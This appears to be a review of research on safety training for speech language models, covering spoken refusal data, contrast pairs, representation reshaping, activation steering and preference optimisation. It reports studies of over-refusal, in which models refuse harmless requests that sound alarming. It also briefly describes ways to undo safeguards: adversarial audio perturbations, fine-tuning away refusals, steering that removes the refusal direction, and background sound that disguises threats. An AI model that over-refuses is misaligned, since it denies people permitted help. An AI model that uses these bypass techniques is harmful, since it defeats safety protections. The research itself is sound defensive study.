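For the safety test, 15 speakers of US English read the 180 harmful questions aloud. Each question appears at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. The helpfulness test used 100 harmless requests about code, logic, mathematics and rewriting, voiced by the same TTS system as the training data. The table gives percentages.

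| Model | Test questions | Helpful | Safe | Safe and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, untuned | Written | 27.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL, tuned on the written pairs | Written | 53.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL, tuned on the spoken pairs | Spoken | 42.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | Written | 83.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on the written pairs | Written | 88.0 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
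| Mistral-7B, tuned on the spoken pairs | Spoken | 79.0 | 81.4 | 81.1 |

Most safe answers were also relevant, which rules out mishearing as the main reason for the high scores.

Mistral had a higher safety rate after training on the spoken pairs than on the same pairs in writing. This is weaker evidence for spoken data than it appears, because each model was tested in the form it had trained on. Peri and colleagues trained every speech version on spoken refusals, so their results don't show whether written refusals alone would have worked as well on spoken questions. The results also don't show why Mistral did worse in writing. The speech version trained a projector as well as adapters, so the difference may come from the training set-up as much as from the audio.

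Synthetic voices seem less of a concern, because refusals trained on TTS recordings held up when people read the questions. The transcription stage may have helped by exposing the model to many human speakers. When Peri and colleagues skipped that stage, Mistral's safety rate fell to 63.1% and its relevance rate from 98.9% to 88.9%, so it was understanding less of what it heard. Flan-T5's refusals still carried over from synthetic voices to human ones without the stage, with a safety rate of 98.3%, even though the only human speech in its training came from the encoder's pretraining.

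Flan-T5 is less attractive than its safety rate suggests, because it gave useful answers to only 42% of the harmless requests. The untuned backbone scored 27% on written requests, so much of this is probably lack of ability. But the helpfulness score doesn't distinguish refusals from bad answers, and the test included no harmless requests that sound harmful. Peri and colleagues remark that one of their Mistral models sometimes errs on the side of caution, but they don't measure how often.

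Random background noise undid at most 7.3% of the safe answers, even when one failure in three tries was enough to count. Barely audible changes to the recordings, computed from the model's own weights, undid more than 90%. The training set contained nothing like these altered recordings. Adding noise to the input, a separate defence, blocked most of them.

### Adding ordinary spoken instructions

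A model trained only on refusals could lose its ability to help with anything else. Peri and colleagues added the Alpaca instructions to prevent this, as a spoken form of replay. They retrained three of their models without the instructions to see what difference they made. The third model started from a version of Mistral that they had already tuned for safety on written text.

| Backbone | Helpful without Alpaca | Helpful with Alpaca | Safe without Alpaca | Safe with Alpaca |
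|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 24.0 | 42.0 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0 | 79.0 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| Mistral-7B, already tuned for safety | 54.0 | 81.0 | 91.9 | 84.2 |

For the two plain backbones, harmless instructions raised safety as well as helpfulness. Better understanding of speech can explain little of the safety gain for Mistral, whose relevance rate rose only from 98.3% to 98.9%. The models may simply have benefited from more training data. Removing Alpaca both shrank the training set and changed its content, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

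The backbone with earlier safety training gained 27 points in helpfulness and lost 7.7 in safety. Its safety lead over plain Mistral was 19.4 points without Alpaca and 2.8 with it. Ordinary spoken instructions therefore removed most of the advantage it had from written safety training, even though the mix contained spoken refusals throughout. Harmless fine-tuning does similar damage to other speech models, and this result suggests that adding spoken refusals to the mix does not fully prevent it.

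With 180 different questions, the safety changes for the two Mistral models are each about twice the standard error of a difference between two such samples. The directions of these changes are plausible, but their sizes are uncertain, and Peri and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The rise in helpfulness from 54% to 81% is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The researchers tested only two amounts of the Alpaca data, all of it and none of it. A smaller share might have kept more of the safety while recovering most of the helpfulness.

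The right amount of general data seems to depend on whether the backbone already refuses harmful prompts. A backbone that has never learned to refuse may gain from plenty of general data, while one that already refuses can lose that behavior and probably needs a larger share of refusals to offset the ordinary instructions.

### What developers disclose

Peri and colleagues withheld their training data and models for fear of misuse, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. Developers of widely used speech models tend to publish even less about how they trained refusals.

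Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training a speech encoder and projector around a frozen Llama 3, with spoken dialogue data but no spoken refusals. Meta tested speech safety on MuTox, a collection of recordings labelled for toxic language. With English speech, the 8-billion-parameter model produced toxic output from safe input in 0.84% of cases and safe output from toxic input in 15.09%. These rates measure whether a model repeats or adds offensive language, so they are weak evidence of whether it would refuse a politely worded request for help with fraud.

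Microsoft was more explicit a year later, saying that it made audio safety data for Phi-4-Multimodal by running its text safety datasets through TTS. Those datasets combine public collections about helpful and harmless answers with material written in-house, partly in response to weaknesses that internal testers had found. Microsoft acknowledges that the recordings contain only voices and that the training included no attacks designed specifically for audio. It doesn't give the number of safety examples, so their share of the about 100 million examples (after weighting) used in the whole speech stage could be anything from substantial to negligible.

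In Microsoft's own tests, 3.25% of the model's answers to spoken prompts contained harmful content, compared with 4% of its answers to written prompts. The rate for GPT-4o, a much larger model, was 1% on spoken prompts. Advocates of spoken safety data would hope for similar rates in speech and writing, but Microsoft reports no results for a version trained without that data, so its contribution is unknown.

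Converting written prompts to speech also misses harms that come from the voice itself. Microsoft tested whether Phi-4-Multimodal would guess a speaker's personal attributes, such as race, religion or medical conditions, when asked to from a recording of an unrelated sentence. It did so on 27% of prompts, and Qwen2-Audio did on 49%. A text safety set is unlikely to cover this, because a typed sentence has no voice to judge. Microsoft reduced Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4% with a system prompt, a standing written instruction, rather than more training.

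Savoldi and colleagues searched the documentation of 38 speech models for words such as "safety", "toxicity" and "jailbreak". In their table, seven models have a tick under "safety alignment": Audio Flamingo Next, Raon-Speech, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemma 4, Gemini 3, Nova 2.0 Sonic and gpt-realtime-2. A tick covers data filtering, training or guardrails of any kind, so a developer could get one by filtering toxic text out of the training data, without training the model to refuse spoken requests.

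Other columns list the kinds of input used in safety tests. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 have entries for text and images, while Nova 2.0 Sonic and gpt-realtime-2 have no entry. Only Audio Flamingo Next, Raon-Speech and Phi-4-Multimodal have both a tick and a reported safety test on speech. KRAFTON's *Raon-Speech Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of training: aligning the speech components, pretraining with distillation, and preference optimisation on several tasks. A developer could add spoken refusals in the last stage, but preference optimisation has many other uses, so its use alone doesn't show that a model had safety training.

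A missing tick is weak evidence too. Eight more models, including Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio, have no tick, although safety tests on speech have been reported for them. Roh and colleagues tested Kimi-Audio before fine-tuning it and found that it gave harmful answers to under 5% of harmful spoken prompts. Its refusals may come from its backbone, or from training that its developers did not describe.

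Phi-4-Multimodal looks less safe in outside tests than in Microsoft's own. On RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues judged 16% of its answers unsafe and another 16% controversial, averaged over all types of input. Qwen2-Audio, which has no tick, did better, with 10% and 13%. When the harmful content was spoken, up to 44% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers were unsafe or controversial. Aloufi and colleagues rank Phi-4-Multimodal ahead of Qwen2-Audio on refusals, but they also found that its answers tend to be somewhat more toxic to spoken prompts than to written ones.

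RedVox is a harder and broader test than Microsoft's. Nearly a third of its entries concern stereotypes rather than dangerous requests. It covers five languages, and Phi-4-Multimodal's rate of unsafe answers ranged from 12% in English to 26% in Spanish. Its spoken requests are also unusual because they are split between speech and text. A person says something like "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", and the instruction to explain how is written. If Microsoft's safety recordings contained the whole request, as its spoken questions normally did, the model may have had little training in refusing split requests.

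## Over-refusal and the case for paired harmful and harmless prompts

Spoken refusals do not show a model which part of a request makes it harmful. "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" has a cruel aim, but it also mentions a dog, opens with "how do I teach" and contains the word "kill". If the training data never pairs any of these features with an ordinary answer, a model can fit the examples by refusing every request that contains them. Advocates of contrast pairs therefore want each harmful prompt matched with a similar harmless one that the model learns to answer, such as "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" *SpeechGuard* did not test for this kind of over-refusal.

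### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Much of the evidence that refusals spread this way comes from text models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 96.39% when the researchers reworded the prompts loosely enough to lose several details.

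Generic harmless data did little to prevent over-refusal. With about 22,000 everyday instructions in the training data, the model refused 96% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and 95.75% of a set of school maths problems. Xue and colleagues then replaced those instructions with 248 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones, and the refusal rates fell to 56% and 0.99%. The rate of harmful answers on one test also rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, though it had been 85.71% before any safety training.

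Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation based on gradients. (They are not the group behind SEA.) When a training step teaches a model to refuse prompt $x$, the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity measure:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ is large when a change in the weights affects the model's outputs for the two prompts similarly. Throughout safety training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, $K$ stayed large between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, so refusals of both rose together.

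Adding some alarming but harmless prompts may not be enough to reduce over-refusal. The same researchers added 250 of them to a mix of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. On a test of harmful-sounding requests, the share answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 72% to 69% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The added prompts came from an existing test set and were not matched to the harmful prompts in the training data, which may explain why they helped less than Xue and colleagues' matched prompts.

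López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) test pairs more directly in *Safety for Whom?* They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised its over-refusal rate on a standard set of harmless prompts from 2% to 74%. When they added pairs of harmful and harmless political prompts, refusals on a separate set of pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% for the harmful ones. A developer would usually accept that loss of safety in exchange for the drop in over-refusal.

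### Near-twins in speech models

Yang and colleagues ran the main test of contrast pairs in speech. They fine-tuned three generations of Alibaba's models: Qwen-Audio, which answered more than half of the harmful spoken questions in their tests, Qwen2-Audio and the safer Qwen2.5-Omni. The training prompts came from BeaverTails, the text safety collection, and formed three sets of 1,400:

- Basic has random questions with full written answers from the safe part of BeaverTails. Some questions are harmful and some are harmless.
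- Mirror has 700 harmful questions, 50 from each of 14 categories, and a harmless twin for each. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the twins by changing one to three words.
- Parallel has the same 700 harmful questions, but its 700 harmless questions are random ones, such as "What is hot cold cognition?"

Google's TTS software converted the prompts to speech in randomly chosen US English voices. Each recording came with a short written instruction, such as to answer the question in the audio. Yang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the backbone for ten epochs and kept the speech encoder frozen. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards.

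They compared four kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ordinary SFT taught the full answers in Basic. Two "shallow" variants, one trained on Mirror and one on Parallel, taught only the first token of the answer. For harmful questions that token was "I", as in "I'm sorry", and for harmless ones it was the token the original model would have started with. The "deep" variant used Mirror and taught the model to refuse even after it had produced up to ten tokens of a harmful answer. This variant follows a proposal in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

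The table gives percentages. "Harmful" is the harmful-answer rate for spoken questions with a written instruction.

| Training | Qwen-Audio: harmful | Over-refusal | Qwen2-Audio: harmful | Over-refusal | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.65 | 1.14 | 28.11 | 1.31 | 10.00 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary SFT, Basic | 24.86 | 0.40 | 19.66 | 0.74 | 34.00 | 0.29 |
| Shallow, Mirror | 7.60 | 7.83 | 2.63 | 10.11 | 2.23 | 6.17 |
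| Shallow, Parallel | 2.11 | 18.06 | 1.94 | 16.63 | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Deep, Mirror | 0.34 | 85.49 | 2.51 | 16.69 | 1.94 | 34.23 |

Ordinary SFT made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe in every test. It also raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate from 10.93% to 36.11% on written questions and from 6.17% to 19.83% on purely spoken ones. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of safety data suited to every combination of speech and text. But over-refusal also fell in all three models, so the training may have made them more likely to answer any question, as fine-tuning on harmless data does. The researchers don't report how many of the Basic answers were refusals. Basic also has different questions and much longer target answers than Mirror, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop in safety.

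Mirror and Parallel differ only in the harmless half of their data, which makes the comparison much cleaner. Using harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones lowered over-refusal by 10.2 points on Qwen-Audio, 6.5 on Qwen2-Audio and 1.8 on Qwen2.5-Omni. But all three models also gave harmful answers slightly more often, in speech and in writing. The text experiments with matched prompts showed the same increase. Training a model to answer such prompts seems to weaken its refusals a little.

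With the deep variant, Qwen-Audio's over-refusal rate was 85.49%, which would make the model almost useless. Yang and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the model may have learned to break off and apologise after openings like "The first step is", which harmless answers share. Pairing harmful prompts with nearly identical harmless ones did not prevent this, so how the model learns from the pairs also matters.

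Even with the shallow training, Mirror left over-refusal at four to eight times its original level. One weakness may be the twins themselves. In the cat example, the rewriting removes "kill", so a model can get both questions right by refusing whenever it hears that word. The pair stops the model from refusing questions about dogs, but it would not help with a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. In a better example from GPT-4-Turbo's instructions, "How do I manufacture illegal drugs?" becomes "How do I prevent illegal drugs?", which keeps the alarming words and changes only the aim. A developer probably needs both kinds of twin, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many of each Mirror contains.

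### Moving harmful and harmless prompts apart

Yang and colleagues' own method, Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), also uses the Mirror pairs but has no target answers. It works on the vector that the backbone's last layer produces just before the first token of the answer. The model scores each possible first token by multiplying this vector by a set of fixed weights. If the vector is $v$ and the weights for the token "I" are $w$, the score is

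$$L_I = \sum_p w_p v_p$$

where $p$ runs over the vector's entries. A change $\Delta v_p$ in one entry makes "I" more likely to the extent that $w_p \Delta v_p$ is positive.

The method first needs to know what a refusal looks like inside each model, including Qwen-Audio, which rarely refuses. Yang and colleagues therefore played each harmful question $h_n$ with an added written instruction to refuse because the question violated safety policy. They also played its harmless twin $b_n$ without that instruction, and averaged the differences over all 700 pairs:

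$$\Delta = \frac{1}{700}\sum_{n}\big(\tilde v(h_n) - v(b_n)\big)$$

The tilde marks the vector produced with the instruction to refuse. Some of $\Delta$ reflects the difference in meaning between the two questions, so Yang and colleagues keep only the entries with the largest $w_p\Delta_p$ and set the rest to zero. The result is the safety vector $s$.

Suppose the vectors have four entries instead of thousands, with $w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1, 0.4)$ and $\Delta = (2, -1, 3, -0.5)$. The entrywise products are 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. Keeping the entries of $\Delta$ with the two largest products gives $s = (2, 0, 3, 0)$, and adding $s$ to a prompt's vector raises the score of "I" by 1.3.

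The original model's vectors, $v_0$, then provide the training targets:

$$t(h) = v_0(h) + s, \qquad t(b) = v_0(b) - s$$

Harmful prompts move towards refusal, and harmless prompts move the same distance away from it. In the example, the gap between the two scores for "I" widens by 2.6. Leaving harmless prompts where they were would seem the obvious choice, but pushing them away counteracts the tendency of refusals to spread. The training loss is

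$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{x}\|v_\theta(x) - t(x)\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $x$ runs over all harmful and harmless prompts. The first term is the squared distance from each target. The second is a penalty on the size of the change from the original weights $\theta_0$, which limits forgetting. Yang and colleagues used the same penalty in their four SFT variants.

The table compares the original models with the method and with a version of it without the weight penalty. The chat score comes from AIR-Bench and is out of 10. The other columns are percentages, measured as before.

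| Model | Training | Harmful | Over-refusal | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | None | 56.65 | 1.14 | 6.03 |
| Qwen-Audio | RRS | 7.54 | 2.51 | 5.43 |
| Qwen-Audio | RRS, no penalty | 6.86 | 4.46 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 28.11 | 1.31 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2-Audio | RRS | 5.94 | 2.06 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2-Audio | RRS, no penalty | 5.43 | 9.14 | 6.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 10.00 | 1.66 | 5.59 |
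| Qwen2.5-Omni | RRS | 2.06 | 2.17 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | RRS, no penalty | 1.77 | 2.91 | 5.51 |

RRS raised over-refusal by 0.88 points on average, compared with 6.67 for shallow SFT on the same pairs. Removing the penalty had the largest effect on Qwen2-Audio, where over-refusal more than quadrupled and safety barely changed. RRS was no safer than shallow SFT overall, and on Qwen2-Audio its rate of harmful answers was more than twice as high (5.94% against 2.63%). Qwen-Audio, which needed the most improvement, also became noticeably worse at conversation and speech transcription.

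A version trained without any written input worked about as well. For this test, Yang and colleagues used TTS to convert the instructions to speech too. Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful-answer rate on purely spoken requests fell from 8.63% to 1.60%, while over-refusal rose from 1.49% to 2.17%.

The results probably overstate a little how well the method works, because Yang and colleagues chose how much of $\Delta$ to keep for each model by comparing scores on the same benchmark they report. On Qwen2-Audio, for example, they kept the top 25% of entries because keeping about 51% raised over-refusal to 3.89%. All three models also come from one family, in which refusals usually start with "I". The method would need adjusting for models or languages with more varied refusals.

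### Weighing harmful answers against needless refusals

To compare these methods on both kinds of error, Yang and colleagues subtract the rise in over-refusal from the fall in harmful answers and call the result Net Safety Improvement. For RRS on Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers fell by 28.11 − 5.94 = 22.17 points and over-refusal rose by 2.06 − 1.31 = 0.75 points, so the Net Safety Improvement is 22.17 − 0.75 = 21.42. Shallow SFT on Mirror scores 16.68, and shallow SFT on Parallel scores 10.85.

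The score gives a percentage point of harmful answers the same weight as a point of needless refusals, which makes sense only if harmful and harmless requests are equally common or the developer has some other reason to balance them. Suppose instead that only 100 of every 10,000 requests to Qwen2-Audio are harmful, and that the test rates apply to all of them. The traffic mix is invented, but the consequences follow from the published rates:

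| Training | Net safety score | Harmful answers prevented | Needless refusals added | Refusals added per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRS | 21.42 | 22 | 74 | 3 |
| Shallow SFT, Mirror | 16.68 | 25 | 871 | 34 |
| Shallow SFT, Parallel | 10.85 | 26 | 1,517 | 58 |

All three scores are well above zero, but users would experience the methods very differently. With this mix, the net score suits only a developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as 99 needless refusals. That weighting might be reasonable if the harmful answer explains how to make a weapon, but much less so if it is a rude joke. Someone who cares even more about harmful answers could prefer Mirror SFT to RRS, but it adds about 240 refusals for each of the roughly three extra harmful answers it prevents.

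Everyday traffic would probably produce fewer refusals than this, because most harmless requests don't resemble harmful ones. *SARSteer* reports that one safety prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals by 14.4 points on harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, but by only 1.55 points on general questions about audio. If just 5% of the harmless requests in the invented mix were as tricky as the test questions, and the rest were unaffected, RRS would add about 4 refusals and Mirror SFT about 44. A developer therefore needs to know how often users make borderline requests before deciding how much over-refusal to accept.

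### When only the background makes a request harmless

Paired text prompts can't cover every harmless request that sounds alarming, because sometimes only the background sound shows what the speaker means. For example, someone who asks how to make an opponent drop faster might be planning an assault, but the sound of gloves hitting a bag and a bell ringing suggests they're training for a boxing match. *AOR-Bench* tests whether speech models use such clues.

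Its developers wrote scripts for 50 scenes from farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sport. They used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to turn the scripts into videos and kept only the soundtracks, which they found more coherent than sound from an audio generator. Gemini 3 then described each soundtrack and suggested lines that would sound harmful alone but harmless in that setting. After the developers revised these lines by hand, four language models voted on whether each was harmless in context. Text-to-speech software voiced ten lines for each scene, and mixing these with the soundtracks gave 500 recordings. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000.

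Three people checked 50 of the recordings. By majority vote, they judged 92.0% of the lines harmful without the background and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless. So a few of the refusals that the benchmark counts as mistakes may be justified.

The table shows how often each of the 12 models refused the full recordings and how often it refused the same speech without background sound. *AOR-Bench* defines its trade-off score as the harmonic mean of the refusal rate for speech alone and the share of full recordings that the model did not refuse. The rates for speech alone are calculated from the published trade-off scores and over-refusal rates.

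| Model | Over-refusal, full recording (%) | Refusal, speech alone (%) | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 | 82.80 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0 | 41.2 | 54.84 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2 | 26.0 | 39.22 |
| Step-Audio-2-Mini | 26.8 | 63.6 | 68.06 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90.4 | 78.90 |
| Gemini 2 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 54.16 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8 | 41.6 | 48.17 |
| Gemini 3 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 55.90 |
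| Step-Audio-2 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 55.90 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4 | 56.8 | 55.68 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 68.8 | 58.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.2 | 82.6 | 47.97 |

A low over-refusal rate can mean that a model refuses little. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only about a quarter of the lines that sounded harmful, whatever the background. GPT-Audio refused the harmless recordings as often as the harmful ones, so on average a harmless background did not reduce its refusals.

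Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio appear to make the best use of context, but their results could also come from misheard speech. Background sound can make speech harder to understand, and a model that misses the alarming words is unlikely to refuse. Human checkers found the recorded speech clear, but the benchmark does not test whether the models understood it or gave useful answers. It also counts statements of inability, such as "I cannot see", as refusals.

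When the developers added a written description of the background, average over-refusal fell in every model. This suggests that many models fail to extract the context from the sound or to connect it with the request. Over-refusal also fell when the developers told three of the models to describe the background and work out the speaker's likely intent before answering. It dropped from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio, from 43.2% to 20.6% for MiMo-V2-Omni and from 31.17% to 5.20% for Gemini 3. Gemini 3's starting rate is lower here than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. The developers don't report the same test on harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from greater willingness to answer anything.

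They also tried changing the activations of three open models. For each model, they computed the average difference between its activations for the pseudo-harmful recordings and for the harmful speech, and subtracted that difference as the model ran. Over-refusal fell, but so did refusals of harmful speech, and the trade-off score got worse.

By contrast, system prompts that told models to follow strict ethical guidelines generally raised over-refusal, in some cases to 100%, although MiMo-Audio barely changed. Such prompts also increase refusals of plainer harmless requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defensive prompt on ten open speech models. The prompt cut harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests from 7.1% to 0.3%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. A separate classifier that screened the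 audio had smaller effects, cutting harmful answers to 4.4% and raising refusals of harmless requests to 30.7%.

The speaker's voice had a smaller effect, with no clear pattern. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of recordings with a male voice and 41.8% with a female voice. Faster speech raised over-refusal in Gemini 2.5 and lowered it in MiMo-V2-Omni.

Mirror pairs change the words of a request, whereas *AOR-Bench* keeps the words and changes the background sound. Training on pairs that differ only in background sound might teach a model to take that sound into account, but none of these experiments tried it. The risk is that anyone could then play gym noises behind a genuine threat to make it seem harmless.

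### Steering refusals without retraining

*SARSteer*, short for Safe-Ablated Refusal Steering, is the main alternative to training on pairs. It also uses harmful questions with harmless counterparts, but only to compute a vector. It adds this vector to the model's activations as the model answers, without changing the weights.

To find the vector, its developers play 100 harmful recordings twice, once normally and once with the written sentence "I cannot assist with that" added to the instruction. At each layer of the backbone they subtract the average activation in the normal case, $\mu$, from the average with the added sentence, $\mu_r$:

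$$\hat v = \mu_r - \mu$$

Adding $\hat v$ to every request would make the model refuse more harmless ones too. The developers therefore run the 100 harmless twins and use principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which their activations vary most. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, then

$$\hat v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,\hat v_\perp$$

The first equation removes the part of $\hat v$ that lies along the harmless directions, and the second adds a tenth of what remains to the activation $h$. In two dimensions, if harmless activations varied only along the first axis and $\hat v$ were $(3, 4)$, the remaining vector would be $(0, 4)$.

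Like *SARSteer*, RRS finds its direction with a written instruction to refuse. But RRS learns opposite changes for harmful and harmless prompts, while *SARSteer* adds the same vector to both and relies on harmless prompts being less sensitive to it.

*SARSteer* builds its test, Figstep-audio, by rewriting harmful questions into harmless ones with similar wording and voicing both. On Qwen2-Audio, its method lowered the harmful-answer rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. FSD, a safety prompt adapted from image models, lowered it to 12.0% but raised refusals of the harmless versions from 21.6% to 63.6%. With AdaShield, a similar prompt, the harmful-answer rate was 30.0% and the model refused 36.0% of the harmless versions.

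*SARSteer* compares methods by their balanced refusal rate, the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. This rate rose from 70.20% to 79.95% on Qwen2-Audio and from 61.40% to 88.80% on Kimi-Audio. A model that refused everything would score 50%. AdaShield scored 52.60% on Kimi-Audio, so the fact that it gave no harmful answers there means little.

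Results on newer models are more mixed. The table shows percentages on Figstep-audio.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful | Over-refusal | Qwen3-Omni: harmful | Over-refusal | Voxtral-Mini: harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 0.4 |
| AdaShield | 25.2 | 54.4 | 3.6 | 55.2 | 2.4 | 54.0 |
| FSD | 28.2 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 35.2 | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 31.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 0.8 |

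*SARSteer* kept over-refusal very low, but Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral-Mini still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. The balanced refusal rate fell slightly on Voxtral-Mini. On another recent model, MiDashengLM, steering eliminated harmful answers on this test, but the balanced rate also fell, from 57.2% to 53.2%.

*SARSteer* also tests a simpler method that steers activations from the harmful average towards the harmless one. This raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate to 84.0%. The paper attributes the failure to a wide gap between harmful and harmless speech inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the steering makes the model process harmful requests as harmless ones, so it is less likely to refuse them. Foo and Lee similarly weakened refusals by removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. If this explanation is right, outperforming this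 baseline is only weak evidence for *SARSteer*'s own method.

*SARSteer*'s comparison with RRS is not a fair test of the two methods at their best, because its developers retrained RRS on Qwen2-Audio with 100 samples, while Yang and colleagues had used 700 pairs. The harmful-answer rate after retraining stayed at about 52%. This suggests that *SARSteer* needs less data, and it was also quicker to prepare, taking 266 seconds against 1,145 for RRS. The published rates for the two methods aren't comparable, since undefended Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers 28.11% of the time in one paper's main test and 51.60% in the other's.

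Some of that difference may come from the judges. When people checked 500 answers for *SARSteer*, they found that the automatic judge had called 43 safe answers unsafe and 3 unsafe answers safe. In most comparisons on harmless questions, *SARSteer* counts refusals by searching for set phrases, including "avoid" and "It's important to note". An ordinary answer about obtaining a bank statement could easily contain either. This may be why undefended Qwen2-Audio appears to refuse 21.6% of harmless questions in *SARSteer* but 1.31% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

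Steering can also affect the quality of answers when the model does not refuse. *SARSteer* raised the average AIR-Bench score by only 0.1 points on Qwen2-Audio and lowered it by the same amount on Kimi-Audio. In text models, Lu, Xu and colleagues found larger losses with two other steering methods. An automatic judge comparing Qwen2.5-7B's answers with and without steering preferred the steered answers 35.7% of the time for one method and 45.5% for the other.

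*SARSteer* is easy to adjust or switch off, which suits a company that runs its own model and wants different settings for different products. It is less useful for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the steering vector. Fine-tuning can also undo refusals stored in the weights, but that takes data and some work.

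## The case for preference optimisation after supervised training

In Yang and colleagues' tests, speech models still refused several times as many harmless requests after SFT on contrast pairs as before it. Advocates of preference optimisation argue that SFT is limited because it only shows a model what to say. Training on a refusal makes that refusal more probable and all other answers together less probable, but it does not single out the harmful reply as the one to avoid. A preference pair contains both answers, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful reply. If the data also includes harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, the model may learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more exactly.

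### The DPO loss for a spoken prompt

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference, normally the model as it stood after SFT. For safety training, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gives a refusal as the preferred answer and a reply with harmful content as the rejected one. If $x$ is a spoken prompt, $y^+$ the refusal and $y^-$ the harmful reply, the loss is

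$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with trainable weights $\theta$ gives to the whole answer $y$ given the spoken input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference's probability for the same answer. Each logarithm of a fraction is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ scales the log-ratios, so with a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference is enough to lower the loss.

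Take the spoken question "How do I forge a doctor's signature on a sick note?" At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training moves the log-ratio to +5 for the refusal and −5 for the harmful answer. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1 \times (5-(-5))\big) = -\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$$

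A log-ratio of 5 means the refusal is about 148 times as likely as before. For a 30-token refusal, that is an average increase of only about 18% in the probability of each token.

For a harmless twin, such as "How do I get a doctor's signature on a sick note?", the helpful answer becomes $y^+$ and the refusal $y^-$. Suppose that training on the forgery question has also made the model more likely to refuse this one, so that the refusal has a log-ratio of +3 and the helpful answer −1. The loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.913$, higher than at the start. The update is also larger, because it scales with $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the loss. That factor is 0.60 for this pair, compared with 0.50 at the start and 0.27 for the forgery pair once its loss has fallen to 0.313. DPO therefore makes its largest corrections where the model has learned to refuse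 harmless prompts.

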